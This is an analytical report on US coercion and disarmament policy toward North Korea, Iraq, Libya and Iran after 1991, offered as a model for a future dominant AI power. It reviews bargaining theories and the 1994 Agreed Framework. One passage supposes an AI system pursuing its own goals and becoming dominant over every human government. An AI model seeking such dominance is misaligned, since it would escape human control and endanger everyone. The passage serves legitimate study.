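# United States Policy Toward Nuclear "Rogue States," 1991–2015, as a Model for a Dominant AI Power

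## What is being compared with what?

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left the United States as the world's only great power. Over the next quarter-century, American governments tried to make a few much weaker states give up weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They focused mostly on North Korea, Iraq, Libya and Iran. The United States offered concessions, imposed sanctions, negotiated disarmament and, in Iraq, invaded. The results were poor for so strong a country. By the end of 2015, North Korea had carried out three nuclear tests, Iraq was still fighting an insurgency that grew out of the invasion, Libya had disarmed and then fallen into civil war, and Iran had just accepted limits on its nuclear work that would hold for only a few years.

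Artificial intelligence (AI) could create a similar imbalance. A state, a coalition or an AI system might become far stronger than everyone else while weaker actors could still cause a catastrophe. No such *dominant AI power* exists to study, but the United States after 1991 is the nearest modern case of an actor with no equal trying to disarm actors it could easily defeat.

### One great power

Political scientists call a world *unipolar* when one state is militarily far stronger than any other, and they call that state the unipole. The American lead was large. *American Primacy in Perspective* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2002) estimated that in 2003 the United States would spend more on defense than the next 15 to 20 countries combined, while spending only 3.5 percent of its national income. No earlier leading power had been strong both at sea and on land. Britain had the best navy of the nineteenth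 century, but France and Russia each outspent it and had more men under arms. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union matched the United States in overall military strength.

Then the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia's economy shrank and Japan's stagnated, while the American economy went through a long boom. No coalition formed to restore the balance of power. Brooks and Wohlforth attribute this largely to geography. The United States lies between two oceans, whereas China, Russia, Japan and Germany have strong neighbors. If any of them had armed against the United States, it would have alarmed those neighbors first.

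The 1991 war over Kuwait showed the effect of the American military lead in battle. Iraq had the fifth-largest army in the world and more than 3,000 tanks, and American forces drove it out of Kuwait. Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* puts American combat deaths at 148, but warns that preponderant military power "does not necessarily get states what they want."

Some scholars concluded from that gap between strength and results that the world was not unipolar. Samuel Huntington argued in 1999 that a unipole could settle important international issues alone, which the United States could not do. Brooks and Wohlforth replied that he had raised the standard for unipolarity, which had only ever meant the absence of a rival. Their definition suits this report better because it separates a country's strength from its success, so we can ask why strength did not produce success.

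Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* adds a distinction that matters for AI. A unipole leaves other states real freedom of action, whereas a *hegemon* could control the outward behavior of all the others. Monteiro's theory does not apply to hegemons. Monteiro also sorts the other states by whether they could plausibly avoid defeat if the unipole attacked. Every nuclear-armed country could, which puts North Korea in the same class as China. Seen this way, American policy toward the four countries was an attempt to stop weak states from joining that class.

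### The "rogue state" label

"Rogue," "pariah" and "outlaw" once described governments that brutalized their own people, such as Pol Pot's in Cambodia or Idi Amin's in Uganda. Robert Litwak, who had directed nonproliferation policy on the White House's National Security Council staff, writes in *Regime Change 2.0* (2008) that around 1980 the criterion became conduct abroad, particularly sponsoring terrorism and seeking WMD. The 1991 Gulf War made such states an urgent concern. Secretary of Defense Richard Cheney spoke of preparing for the "Iraqs of the future," and United Nations inspectors then found far larger weapons programs in Iraq than anyone had expected.

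According to the Hoover Institution, the term was first used officially by President Clinton in a Brussels speech warning Europeans about missiles from "rogue states such as Iran and Libya." His national security adviser, Anthony Lake, built a strategy around the label. In *Confronting Backlash States*, Lake (1994) named five such states: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Cuba. He wanted the United States to contain these regimes and eventually transform them. For Iran and Iraq he proposed "dual containment," after earlier attempts to build up each against the other had ended in disaster. *Post–cold War Policy*, from American Foreign Relations, quotes the article at length and shows that Lake based his case on American strength. He argued that as "the sole super-power" the country had a special responsibility to deal with such states.

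Litwak became the best-known critic of the category. Cuba was on the list because Cuban émigrés had influence in American politics, although it had no WMD program and did not sponsor terrorism. Syria had both WMD programs and links to terrorists but stayed off because Washington wanted its help in the Middle East peace process. Litwak also objected that once officials had called a government a rogue, their opponents treated any deal with it as appeasement, and officials had to apply a single strategy of isolation to very different countries. The Wilson Center's *"Rogue States" Approach Is Counterproductive, Claims Author of New Book* reports Litwak's complaint that unilateral sanctions on Iran, Libya and Cuba had set the United States against its closest friends.

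*Rogue Rage*, a hostile review of Litwak's book in the Washington Examiner, defended the label. It rejected the idea that the designation owed less to the conduct of North Korea, Iraq and Iran than to the Americans who applied it. All three did behave aggressively at one time or another, but the label still creates a problem for policy, because a government that has publicly called another a rogue will find it hard to reward it for good behavior or to believe it when it complies. The Clinton administration came to hold a similar view. In June 2000 it switched to "states of concern," and officials admitted that some of these countries had taken steps to meet American demands and had complained that they were still called rogues. George W. Bush's administration brought "rogue state" back.

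### Why weak states with these weapons caused alarm

Officials and commentators gave several reasons to fear rogue governments, and the reasons are not very consistent with one another. One was that these governments could not be deterred. Madeleine Albright, Clinton's second secretary of state, said in 1997 that they existed "with the sole purpose of destroying the system." After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration also feared that a rogue government would give a weapon to terrorists, who would not hesitate to use it.

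Another fear was that these governments would act rationally and use nuclear weapons as leverage. *Rehearsal for Crises to Come*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial from the time of former president Jimmy Carter's 1994 visit to North Korea, described a North Korean nuclear missile that could reach all of South Korea and most of Japan. Richer neighbors would then have to listen to a poor state, and might accommodate it or build bombs of their own. In a repeat of the Cuban missile crisis, the editorial warned, "it could be our side that backs down." The editorial was not a statement of government policy, but it describes the bargaining problem better than Albright's remark does. A state that wants to survive and be heard will respond to threats and offers, while one that wants only destruction has to be removed or contained.

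Nuclear weapons give a small country this standing because they let it destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. The political scientist James Fearon takes this point from the economist Thomas Schelling in a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but Fearon judges it "quite secure against invasion." This is an example of *catastrophic leverage*, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on a stronger actor without being able to defeat it.

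| Country | What it had or sought | Main US instrument | Position in 2015 | Position now (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Nuclear weapons and missiles; advanced program by 1994 | Aid in return for a freeze (1994), later sanctions | Three nuclear tests (2006, 2009, 2013) | Nuclear-armed |
| Iraq | Chemical weapons; nuclear and biological programs, mostly before 1991 | Sanctions, inspections and air strikes after 1991; invasion in 2003 | No state WMD program; Saddam Hussein's government gone since 2003 | No state WMD program |
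| Libya | Chemical weapons; covert nuclear program until 2003 | Sanctions, then a negotiated deal (2003) | Nuclear program gone; civil war after the fall of Muammar al-Qaddafi in 2011 | No known WMD program |
| Iran | Uranium enrichment, and with it *nuclear latency*: the capacity to build a bomb without having built one | Sanctions, then negotiation | Agreement of July 2015 to limit enrichment in return for sanctions relief | Agreement defunct; the United States left it in 2018 and has since attacked Iran |

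North Korea is the only one of the four states in the table with a nuclear arsenal and the only one that the United States has not attacked since 1991, but the arsenal cannot be the whole explanation. North Korea already had conventional leverage in 1994, twelve years before its first nuclear test. The Clinton administration considered air strikes on its nuclear facilities that year but decided against them for fear that the North would invade South Korea.

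### Kinds of threat

*Coercion* is the use of threats to influence what another actor does. It takes two main forms. *Deterrence* aims to stop an actor from doing something it has not yet done, as when the United States warns North Korea that its government would not survive an invasion of the South. *Compellence* aims to make an actor change course or give something up. The threat of war if Iraq did not leave Kuwait by January 15, 1991, was compellent, and so was nearly every later demand that one of the four countries disarm.

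*Extortion* is compellence for gain, such as threatening to sell plutonium abroad unless neighboring countries send fuel. *Preventive war* means starting a war to stop an adversary from becoming more dangerous later, when no attack is imminent. A state may turn to it when it does not trust threats to work. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the usual example. Striking an army already massing on the border would be preemption, which international law treats more leniently.

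Every threat also contains a promise that the target will be left alone if it complies. A very strong state can struggle to make that promise believable, because the forces that make its threats credible would also let it attack a target that has complied. The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this the *assurance dilemma*.

### The AI counterpart

The most discussed candidates for a dominant AI power are the United States and China. Kreps and colleagues discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly in the context of the rivalry between these two states. AGI here means roughly a system that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people and with some autonomy. The relevant actors could include more than states. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) counts AI companies and other non-state groups among the key players, and much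 of that research agenda concerns AI systems that pursue their own goals. If such a system became dominant, every human government would be on the weaker side. Fearon's chapter offers little help with that case because he says he has no considered view on artificial agents as threats in their own right.

If the dominant power is a state, the closest match to North Korea is a nuclear-armed country without advanced AI. That country could threaten the stronger one with missiles or, if missile defenses improved greatly, with small nuclear devices that agents smuggle into its cities the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon worries more about terrorist groups, individuals, and groups with murky ties to governments. He expects AGI to make biological, chemical, and perhaps radiological weapons easier to acquire. He also expects influence campaigns that erode a society's trust in its institutions.

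Not all of these dangers give an actor leverage. To bargain with a threat, an actor must be able to withhold the harm if it gets what it wants. A government can do this by not launching its missiles, but a sect that intends to release a pathogen whatever anyone offers has nothing to trade, even though it is extremely dangerous. The history of the four countries is therefore relevant to actors that can bargain and much less relevant to those that can't.

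### Does dominance bring peace?

The Center on Long-Term Risk, for which Clifton wrote, researches how to prevent destructive conflict between powerful AI systems. Its agenda says that a single dominant actor looks preferable at first sight, because conflict should become less likely once that actor is dominant. But it adds that "the analysis is likely not so simple," and asks which distributions of power carry the least risk of catastrophe.

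A small model in the agenda, adapted from one by the political scientist Robert Powell, shows the reasoning behind the hopeful view. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting reduces each country's payoff by *c*. If both fight, the first expects *pd* − *c* and the second (1 − *p*)*d* − *c*. A country that surrenders gets 0. If *d* is 100, *c* is 20 and *p* is 0.95, the weaker country expects −15 from fighting and 0 from surrendering, so it surrenders and the stronger one takes the territory without a war.

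Clifton's model assumes that both sides lose the same amount by fighting, which is no longer true when the weaker side has catastrophic leverage. Suppose the weaker country could do damage worth 200 before it lost. The stronger country would then expect 95 − 200, or −105, from a war it would almost certainly win. Each side would do better to yield if it were sure the other would stand firm, and each hopes the other will yield first. This is close to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. Clifton uses Chicken elsewhere in the agenda to show how two rational players can end up crashing. The agenda does not apply the game to a dominant power and a weak one, but that application follows directly from changing the stronger country's loss from fighting.

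To support its doubt, the agenda cites three works of international relations, by Deutsch and Singer, by Waltz, and by Christensen and Snyder. All three concern worlds with two or more great powers, so little in them applies to a world with one. Monteiro noted in 2011 that scholars still had no theory of how unipolar systems work. The leading optimist, William Wohlforth, argued that opposing the United States would hurt weaker states so much that they would side with it. Monteiro answered that the harm varies from state to state, and that some weak states stand to lose more by siding with the United States than by opposing it. During the Cold War, a superpower might have protected and restrained these states, but in a unipolar world they have no such sponsor.

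Monteiro counts the United States as at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War, or 59 percent. Great powers spent 16 percent of their years at war in the bipolar period from 1946 to 1989, and 18 percent in the multipolar period before it. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because the unipolar sample is one country over two decades, which Monteiro concedes is too short a period to test the theory. They do count against the expectation that fighting stops once one side is dominant. The American wars were over Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and none of the opponents had nuclear weapons.

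The American experience can therefore guide thinking about a dominant AI power only if two conditions hold. First, the weaker side must keep real leverage. If advanced AI let its owner block every missile and find every smuggled device, the owner would be a hegemon in Monteiro's sense and would have little need to bargain. Fearon thinks this is unlikely where the weaker side has nuclear weapons. Second, removing that leverage by force must involve greater losses than the dominant power will accept. The first condition can hold without the second, because a weapons program may be a real danger in five years and still be possible to destroy today with little loss. A dominant power that sees such an opening has a reason to strike before it closes.

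## Why do strong states so often fail to coerce weak ones?

America's trouble coercing North Korea, Iraq, Libya and Iran fits a wider pattern. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) cites studies from 1978, 1994 and 2003 that estimated American threats worked 18, 29 and 31 percent of the time. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) counted threats by every country and found that countries with a larger military budget than their target got what they demanded only 36 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for countries with a smaller one.

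### What counts as success

Some counts are much higher, partly because scholars disagree about what to count. Todd Sechser, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, used strict rules for the 210 threats he counted. A government had to demand openly that another government make a material change, such as giving up territory or admitting weapons inspectors, and had to threaten force if it refused. Sechser left out threats against rebels and terrorists, and threats without explicit demands. He included threats that may have been insincere, such as the American ultimatum to Iraq in 2003, because a target cannot always tell at the time. He counted a threat as successful only if the target complied with the main substance of the demand. The 1990 demand that Iraq leave Kuwait therefore counts as a failure, even though American forces soon drove the Iraqis out.

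In *On Death Ground*, the political scientist Phil Haun (2010) examines 116 crises between a great power and a much weaker state, and finds that coercion succeeded in just over half of them. In *Coercion, Survival, and War*, Haun (2015) finds 23 attempts by the United States to coerce weak states, about half of which failed. His definition of coercion includes limited force, such as the air campaigns over Bosnia in 1995 and Kosovo in 1999, so a target that gives in only under bombing can still count as a success. *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy*, which covers more than 100 incidents between 1991 and 2018, also reports that American coercion failed as often as it succeeded.

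Pauly's own count is the most favorable. He lists 21 attempts to stop a nuclear program through threats of sanctions or force, 15 of which won some concession. He counts any real change in the program, such as closing a facility or canceling a purchase, as a concession, even if it did not last. The list of successes includes North Korea's 1994 freeze and two agreements with Iran that lasted two and three years. The list also includes pressure on friendly governments such as West Germany and South Korea.

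| Count | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser | 210 military threats by any state, 1918–2001 | Compliance with the main substance of the demand | 41 percent overall, 36 percent for the stronger side |
| Haun | 116 crises between great powers and weak states, 1918–2003 | The target concedes to threats or limited force | Just over half |
| Haun | 23 American attempts against weak states | The same | About half |
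| Pauly | 21 attempts to stop nuclear programs | Any concession, even a temporary one | 71 percent |

Strong states probably fail about half to two-thirds of the time when they demand something substantial, though they get small or temporary concessions more easily. That is a high failure rate for countries that would almost certainly win a war. But the past success rate can't be read as the chance that the next threat will work, because governments choose when to make threats and how much to demand, and a strong government can demand a lot.

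### Why there should be a deal

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them. James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) argues that a theory of war must therefore explain why they didn't agree on a division instead. Suppose a strong state wants something worth 100 that a weak state holds. The strong state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each side 15. Fighting is then worth 60 − 15 = 45 on average to the strong state and 40 − 15 = 25 to the weak one. Both do better under any division that gives the strong state more than 45 and less than 75. In general, both sides prefer a division to war if the strong state's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>S</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>W</sub>, where *p* is its chance of winning and *c*<sub>S</sub> and *c*<sub>W</sub> are the strong and weak states' costs of war as shares of the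 prize.

If both sides know these numbers, the strong state can demand 75, or slightly less, and the weak state will agree. A more powerful state would demand more. Power affects the size of the concession, and every threat works.

Fearon gave two main reasons why real states miss such deals. The first is that each side knows its own strength and willingness to fight better than its opponent does, and has a reason to exaggerate both. The second is the *commitment problem*, in which two sides fail to agree because one of them will later have reason to break its promise. When Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it also gave up its border fortifications and could not hold Germany to the agreement afterward. Any demand for disarmament creates some of this problem, because complying means giving up part of the means to resist the next demand.

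Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* shows that the information problem alone can make strong states fail more often. If the strong state in the example does not know whether its target would lose 15 from a war or only 5, a demand of 65 is safe because either kind of target would accept it. A target that would lose 15 would also accept a demand of 75, but the tougher target, which would lose only 5, would fight, leaving the strong state with 45. The higher demand yields more on average if the chance of facing the tougher target is below one in three.

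Suppose the strong state becomes stronger, so that it wins 70 percent of the time and loses only 5 by fighting, while the target's possible losses double to 10 and 30. The safe demand rises to 80 and the bold one to 100. The bold demand is now the better choice even when the chance of a tough target is as high as 57 percent. If the strong state initially has no idea how likely a tough target is, its chance of a failed threat rises from about 6 percent to about 16 percent. It is still better off than before, but it makes riskier demands because it loses less when a threat fails.

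On this account, a low success rate does not necessarily mean the policy is bad. The model also implies that threats should work more often against targets with a reputation for toughness, because the threatening state will have lowered its demand in advance.

### Fear of the next demand

The model so far assumes that the two states meet only once. In reality, a government that gives in today may face another demand next year, so it will not want to look like an easy target. Sechser adds a second dispute to his model to capture this. With the original numbers, the weaker kind of target would accept a demand of 75 in a single dispute. If there is an even chance of a second, equally important dispute, it will accept no more than 70, and if the second dispute is certain, no more than 65. It accepts less because by fighting now it can pass for a tougher state and face a smaller demand later.

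A strong state could account for the damage that conceding would do to a weak state's reputation by demanding less or offering compensation. Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that strong states tend to underestimate this damage and so offer too little.

His main illustration is the Soviet Union's pressure on Finland in 1939. Stalin feared a German attack on Leningrad and wanted a naval base, several islands and a border farther from the city. Soviet negotiators kept asking whether the Finns would give up one island or another. The Finns realized that the Soviets were testing their resolve and refused. The Soviet Union invaded on November 30. Finland lost more territory than Stalin had asked for, but the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, which suggests that both sides would have gained from a smaller deal.

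Finland had a more direct reason to refuse. The three Baltic states gave in to similar Soviet demands that autumn and lost their independence the following year. A government that expects this to happen has reason to refuse even if it doesn't care about its reputation. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue against Sechser that targets often refuse because they expect the strong state to make intolerable demands later whatever they do, so they may as well keep what they have for now. A payment or a face-saving deal may be enough for a target worried about its reputation, but a target that expects further demands regardless has to be convinced that complying will prevent them.

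### Demands a government cannot survive

Haun argues that coercion often fails because of what the strong state demands. A great power with a good chance of winning a war can demand regime change or part of a country's territory, which a government will not give up just to avoid a fight. Haun distinguishes the survival of the state, its regime, and its leader. A target will probably resist a demand that endangers any of them for as long as it can. Even a modest demand can be dangerous if giving in would make a ruler look weak to people plotting a coup.

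This also helps explain why the weaker side so often has more resolve. The great power's survival is not at stake, while the target's may be. According to Haun's introduction, Saddam Hussein chose to face the American ground attack in 1991, with little chance of winning, because he thought conceding would threaten his regime and the Iraqi state.

A sensible great power should anticipate this and either demand less or invade without making a threat first. Haun offers two reasons why great powers often do neither. Leaders miscalculate, or they make a demand they expect the target to reject. A rejected ultimatum makes a war easier to justify at home and at the United Nations, and Haun thinks the first Bush administration used its demand that Iraq leave Kuwait in this way. If so, some threats counted as failures in the statistics had the result that leaders wanted.

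Haun's theory works best for demands like the 2003 ultimatum that Saddam and his sons leave Iraq within 48 hours. It applies less clearly to demands about weapons programs. A government has little reason to see letting inspectors into a laboratory as a threat to its survival, unless it believes the weapons keep its enemies away. The theory also risks circular reasoning, because almost any ruler who resists can afterward be said to have feared for his survival. Avoiding this requires evidence of what the ruler thought at the time.

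Haun is more optimistic than Sechser about promises. He argues that great powers have mostly overcome commitment problems in these crises by bringing other great powers into the talks, trading concessions step by step, and helping the target's leaders avoid embarrassment at home. His evidence is that weak states gave in about half the time, which would be strange if they never believed a great power's promises.

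### Will compliance stop the punishment?

Pauly agrees that targets sometimes believe these promises, and tries to explain when. A threat gives the target a choice only if complying will spare it the punishment. The fool in *King Lear* complains that he is whipped for telling the truth, for lying and for keeping quiet, so he says what he likes. A government that expects sanctions or bombing whatever it does has just as little reason to comply. Pauly calls the promise not to punish a target that complies *coercive assurance*. It differs from a reward because the target avoids harm but gains nothing new.

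The assurance dilemma makes this promise hard to believe, because troops sent to back up a threat could also attack a country that has just disarmed. American officials seem to give the promise little thought. Pauly counted statements in the National Security Strategy, the document in which each administration sets out its aims abroad, and found on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

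Some coercers intend to punish whether or not the target complies. After Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger pressed for air strikes even when the release of the crew was secure, as a lesson to others. Pauly focuses more on coercers who mean to keep their word but cannot convince the target that they will. He finds three sources of this doubt and a remedy for each.

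Coercion can fail when a strong state ties several demands to the same punishment, because meeting one demand may bring no relief. In the 1980s South Africa faced pressure over both its secret nuclear program and apartheid. Its leaders concluded that giving way on the nuclear program would not get sanctions lifted, because the sanctions were meant to end apartheid. The remedy is to separate the demands, so that meeting one of them removes a particular punishment. The Reagan administration tried to do this, but Congress passed comprehensive anti-apartheid sanctions in 1986. Separating demands can require a trade that the coercing state's own public rejects, and many Americans would have thought it wrong to relieve the pressure on an apartheid government in return for nuclear inspections.

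Coercion can also fail when there are several coercers, because one may continue the punishment after another has agreed to stop. In 1757 a French general, the Marquis de Montcalm, accepted the surrender of a British garrison at Fort William Henry and agreed to let it leave. His Native allies, who had traveled hundreds of miles for plunder, did not accept the terms, and some of them attacked the British as they marched out. Today, allies and legislatures make sanctions hurt more, but each may refuse to lift its share. In 2017, for example, the US Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia. A coercer can manage such *spoilers* by keeping them out of the talks, buying them off, or showing that it alone decides whether the punishment goes ahead.

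Finally, a concession can reveal wrongdoing the coercer didn't know about. A government that admits to a secret weapons program may confirm its enemies' worst suspicions and provoke new demands, so it has reason to admit only what they already know. Pauly suggests showing the target how much the coercer has already discovered, so that the target need not fear that a confession will come as a shock. But sharing intelligence may expose its source.

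A coercer can use these remedies without weakening its threat. They can also show that its assurances are sincere, because a government planning to attack anyway has little reason to spend political capital on separating demands or restraining its allies. Pauly tests the theory on South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and argues that concessions followed stronger assurances more often than they followed stronger threats alone.

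### How a bigger threat can backfire

In a hypothetical case, a government values its weapons program at 40, and a stronger state threatens a punishment that would mean a loss of 100. If the government defies the threat, its expected loss is 100 times the chance of punishment. If it complies, its expected loss is 40 plus 100 times the chance that it is punished anyway. It will comply only if the chance of punishment after defiance exceeds the chance after compliance by more than 0.4.

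Suppose the chance of punishment is 0.9 after defiance and 0.2 after compliance. The government expects to lose 90 by defying and 40 + 20 = 60 by complying, so it complies. The stronger state then moves in more forces to make sure. This raises the chance of punishment after defiance to 0.95, but the government now suspects that an invasion is coming in any case, so the chance after compliance rises to 0.6. It now expects to lose 95 by defying and 100 by complying, so it refuses, even though the build-up has made the threat more believable.

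A harsher punishment could make the government comply again. If being punished meant a loss of 200 instead of 100, the government would expect to lose 190 by defying and 160 by complying. A severe enough punishment works as long as complying makes it less likely, but if it is equally likely either way, no level of severity is enough. Sechser's remedy, a payment to the government, would also work in the case where the build-up backfires, provided it was worth more than 5. The payment would have to be made up front or come from someone the government trusts, because a government that doubts the threatening state's promise not to attack would also doubt that state's promise to pay later.

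### Testing the effect of power

In March 2018, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested part of this reasoning in a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and threatened "active measures" if the United States refused. Participants then advised the American government how to respond.

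The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region. They also varied whether China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over some other islands or had pressed Vietnam for further concessions, so that only some participants saw a China with a reputation for restraint.

Chinese superiority made the threat more believable, by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, but it also made people more doubtful, by 0.18 points, that China would leave American forces alone if the United States gave in. A reputation for restraint raised confidence in that assurance by 0.34 points and had almost no effect on belief in the threat. Chinese superiority lowered willingness to resist the demand by 0.18 points on a four-point scale, and a reputation for restraint lowered it by 0.29 points, a drop the researchers put at about 13 percent.

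Power weakened the promise, as the theory predicts, but it strengthened the threat about twice as much, so on balance it made people more willing to give in. This does not support the researchers' broader suggestion that the United States fails at coercion because it is so strong. They point out that the typical participant thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, which left plenty of room for more power to make the threat more believable. If everyone already believed a country's threats, extra power might add little to them and still damage its promises. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The participants were also ordinary citizens of a superpower deciding about another country's islands, and the ruler of a small country deciding whether to disarm may reason differently.

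The more useful finding is that keeping past agreements made the promise of restraint more believable without weakening the threat, so a strong state does not always have to trade one for the other.

### The case for stronger threats

Many scholars and officials still think threats fail mainly because targets do not believe them or do not fear them enough. In *Cheap Threats*, Pfundstein Chamberlain accepts that the United States usually carries out its ultimatums, but argues that they fail because using force now requires little sacrifice from it. As Cebul and colleagues explain the argument, a threat that takes little sacrifice to carry out is a poor signal of resolve. A ruler may fully expect a few nights of air strikes but expect the Americans to stop there. Sechser's bargaining model cannot capture this, because every refusal in the model leads to a full war.

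Sechser's data give this view its best statistical support. When the state making a threat also mobilized troops or held conspicuous maneuvers, it succeeded in 81 of 162 cases (50 percent). Without a show of force, it succeeded in 6 of 48 (12.5 percent). If targets usually feared being punished despite complying more than they feared being punished for defiance, displays of force should have lowered the success rate. But Sechser warns that this is a raw comparison. Governments mobilize when they care most about an issue, and they may succeed because they care rather than because they mobilized. Pauly also concedes that Iran cut back its weapons work in 2003 under severe threats, without any effort to reassure it.

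All these theories allow for frequent failure by strong states, so success rates cannot show which is right. The timing of concessions is more informative. If targets mainly doubt threats, they should give in after a military build-up, even if the coercer has done nothing to reassure them. If Pauly is right, a build-up alone should often produce defiance or a request for guarantees, and the target should concede once the coercer's promise becomes more believable, even if the threat has not grown. Haun's theory predicts that the same target will accept a smaller demand under the same threat. Sechser's predicts that payments will help, and that a target will be easier to coerce when it expects no further disputes.

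Governments rarely change one thing at a time. For example, a state that drops its demand for regime change both reduces its demands and makes its promises more believable, so a concession that follows would fit both Haun's explanation and Pauly's. To tell the two apart, historians need to know what the target's leaders said to one another before they decided. Such records are rare, but in 2003 American forces captured many hours of recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings.

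## What did concessions to North Korea achieve?

No comparable recordings have come out of North Korea, so historians must infer its leaders' aims from what they built, stopped building and asked for. Three times between 1994 and 2012, North Korea limited its nuclear program, or promised to, in return for American aid. The first deal lasted eight years, the second less than two, and the third about six weeks.

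### The crisis of 1993–94

In 1985, North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Its nuclear work centered on Yongbyon, a complex north of Pyongyang. Yongbyon had a small 5-megawatt (electric) reactor and a plant for *reprocessing*, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. A bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

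Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, arrived in 1992. North Korea told them it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. The inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times, and American intelligence agencies thought the North might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The IAEA asked to see two sites where it suspected the North was hiding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

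North Korea suspended the withdrawal that June, a day before it would have taken effect, but the argument over inspections continued. In May 1994 the North began unloading the reactor's fuel rods, about 8,000 of them, in a way that destroyed the evidence of how much plutonium it had made before. The rods held enough plutonium for about five more bombs.

Secretary of Defense William Perry had the Pentagon prepare an attack on Yongbyon with precision weapons. Perry later wrote that the planners were highly confident of destroying the reactor without spreading radioactivity. They were far less confident about what would follow, because North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces near the border, many within range of Seoul. In *The Two Koreas*, the journalist Don Oberdorfer writes that the military told President Clinton that May that it expected a war to cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South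 Korean military casualties in its first 90 days, and to cost more than $61 billion. General Gary Luck, the American commander in South Korea, thought a full-scale war might kill a million people.

Those estimates were for a war, and North Korea might not have started one over a single strike. But even a one-in-ten chance of war meant an expected 54,000 military casualties, not counting civilians. Perry put the strike aside and recommended UN sanctions, backed by reinforcements for the American troops in South Korea. This was also risky, because North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as an act of war, and American officials worried that it would see the reinforcements as preparation for an invasion and attack first.

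On June 16 Clinton and his advisers were at the White House discussing the reinforcements when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. Kim Il Sung, North Korea's founder and ruler, had told Carter that he would freeze the program and let the inspectors stay if the United States returned to talks. Carter then announced the offer live on CNN. Several officials were furious, but the administration accepted it on the added condition that the North neither reprocess the rods nor reload the reactor. Kim Il Sung died three weeks later, and his son and successor, Kim Jong Il, continued the talks.

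Kim Il Sung made his offer when American pressure was at its height, which fits the view that threats fail mainly because they are too weak. But he also made it to a visitor who offered him a way out that didn't look like surrender. We can't tell from the timing whether the pressure or the way out mattered more.

### What each side promised and delivered

American and North Korean negotiators signed the Agreed Framework on October 21, 1994, ending a crisis that had lasted 18 months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. North Korea agreed to shut down the reactor and the reprocessing plant, stop building two much larger reactors, and eventually dismantle all of these facilities. The United States agreed to arrange for two 1,000-megawatt light-water reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord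 of October 1994* describes this type as less useful for making weapons material.

Until the first of these was ready, the North would receive heavy fuel oil. According to NTI, a nonproliferation organization, the schedule was 150,000 tons by October 1995 and 500,000 tons each year after that. Officially, the oil replaced energy North Korea was giving up, but its one working reactor produced hardly any electricity, so the oil mostly compensated it for reactors it had not finished. The two governments also agreed to lower trade barriers, open liaison offices in each other's capitals and later exchange ambassadors. The United States was to give formal assurances that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the North.

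The agreement proceeded in stages so that neither side had to give up everything first. North Korea did not have to account for its past plutonium until the builders had finished much of the reactor project and were ready to install the key nuclear parts. This order made the agreement possible, but it left the hardest steps to the end, and each side could doubt that the other would take them.

| Commitment | Position in autumn 2002 |
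|---|---|
| North Korea: freeze the reactor and reprocessing plant, stop building two larger reactors | Kept, with inspectors at Yongbyon throughout |
| North Korea: store the 8,000 fuel rods until they could leave the country | Rods in sealed containers, still at Yongbyon |
| North Korea: account for past plutonium, then dismantle the plants | Not yet due |
| United States and partners: two light-water reactors, with 2003 as the target date | First concrete poured in August 2002 |
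| United States: 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year | Delivered, often late |
| Both: liaison offices, freer trade, ambassadors | No offices or ambassadors; some American sanctions eased in 2000 |

The freeze was cheap for the United States. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin 2014), a Congressional Research Service report, puts total American aid from 1995 to 2011 at $1.31 billion. More than half, $708 million, was food, most of which the United States sent during and after a famine that killed 5 to 10 percent of North Korea's population. The fuel oil supplied under the Agreed Framework cost $404 million, about $50 million a year. South Korea and Japan paid for most of the work on the reactors.

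The freeze prevented the production of about 50 kilograms of plutonium. The 5-megawatt reactor could make about 6 kilograms a year, roughly enough for one bomb, and it was idle for eight years. The fuel rods held another 25 to 30 kilograms, but they never left the country, and the freeze only delayed their use.

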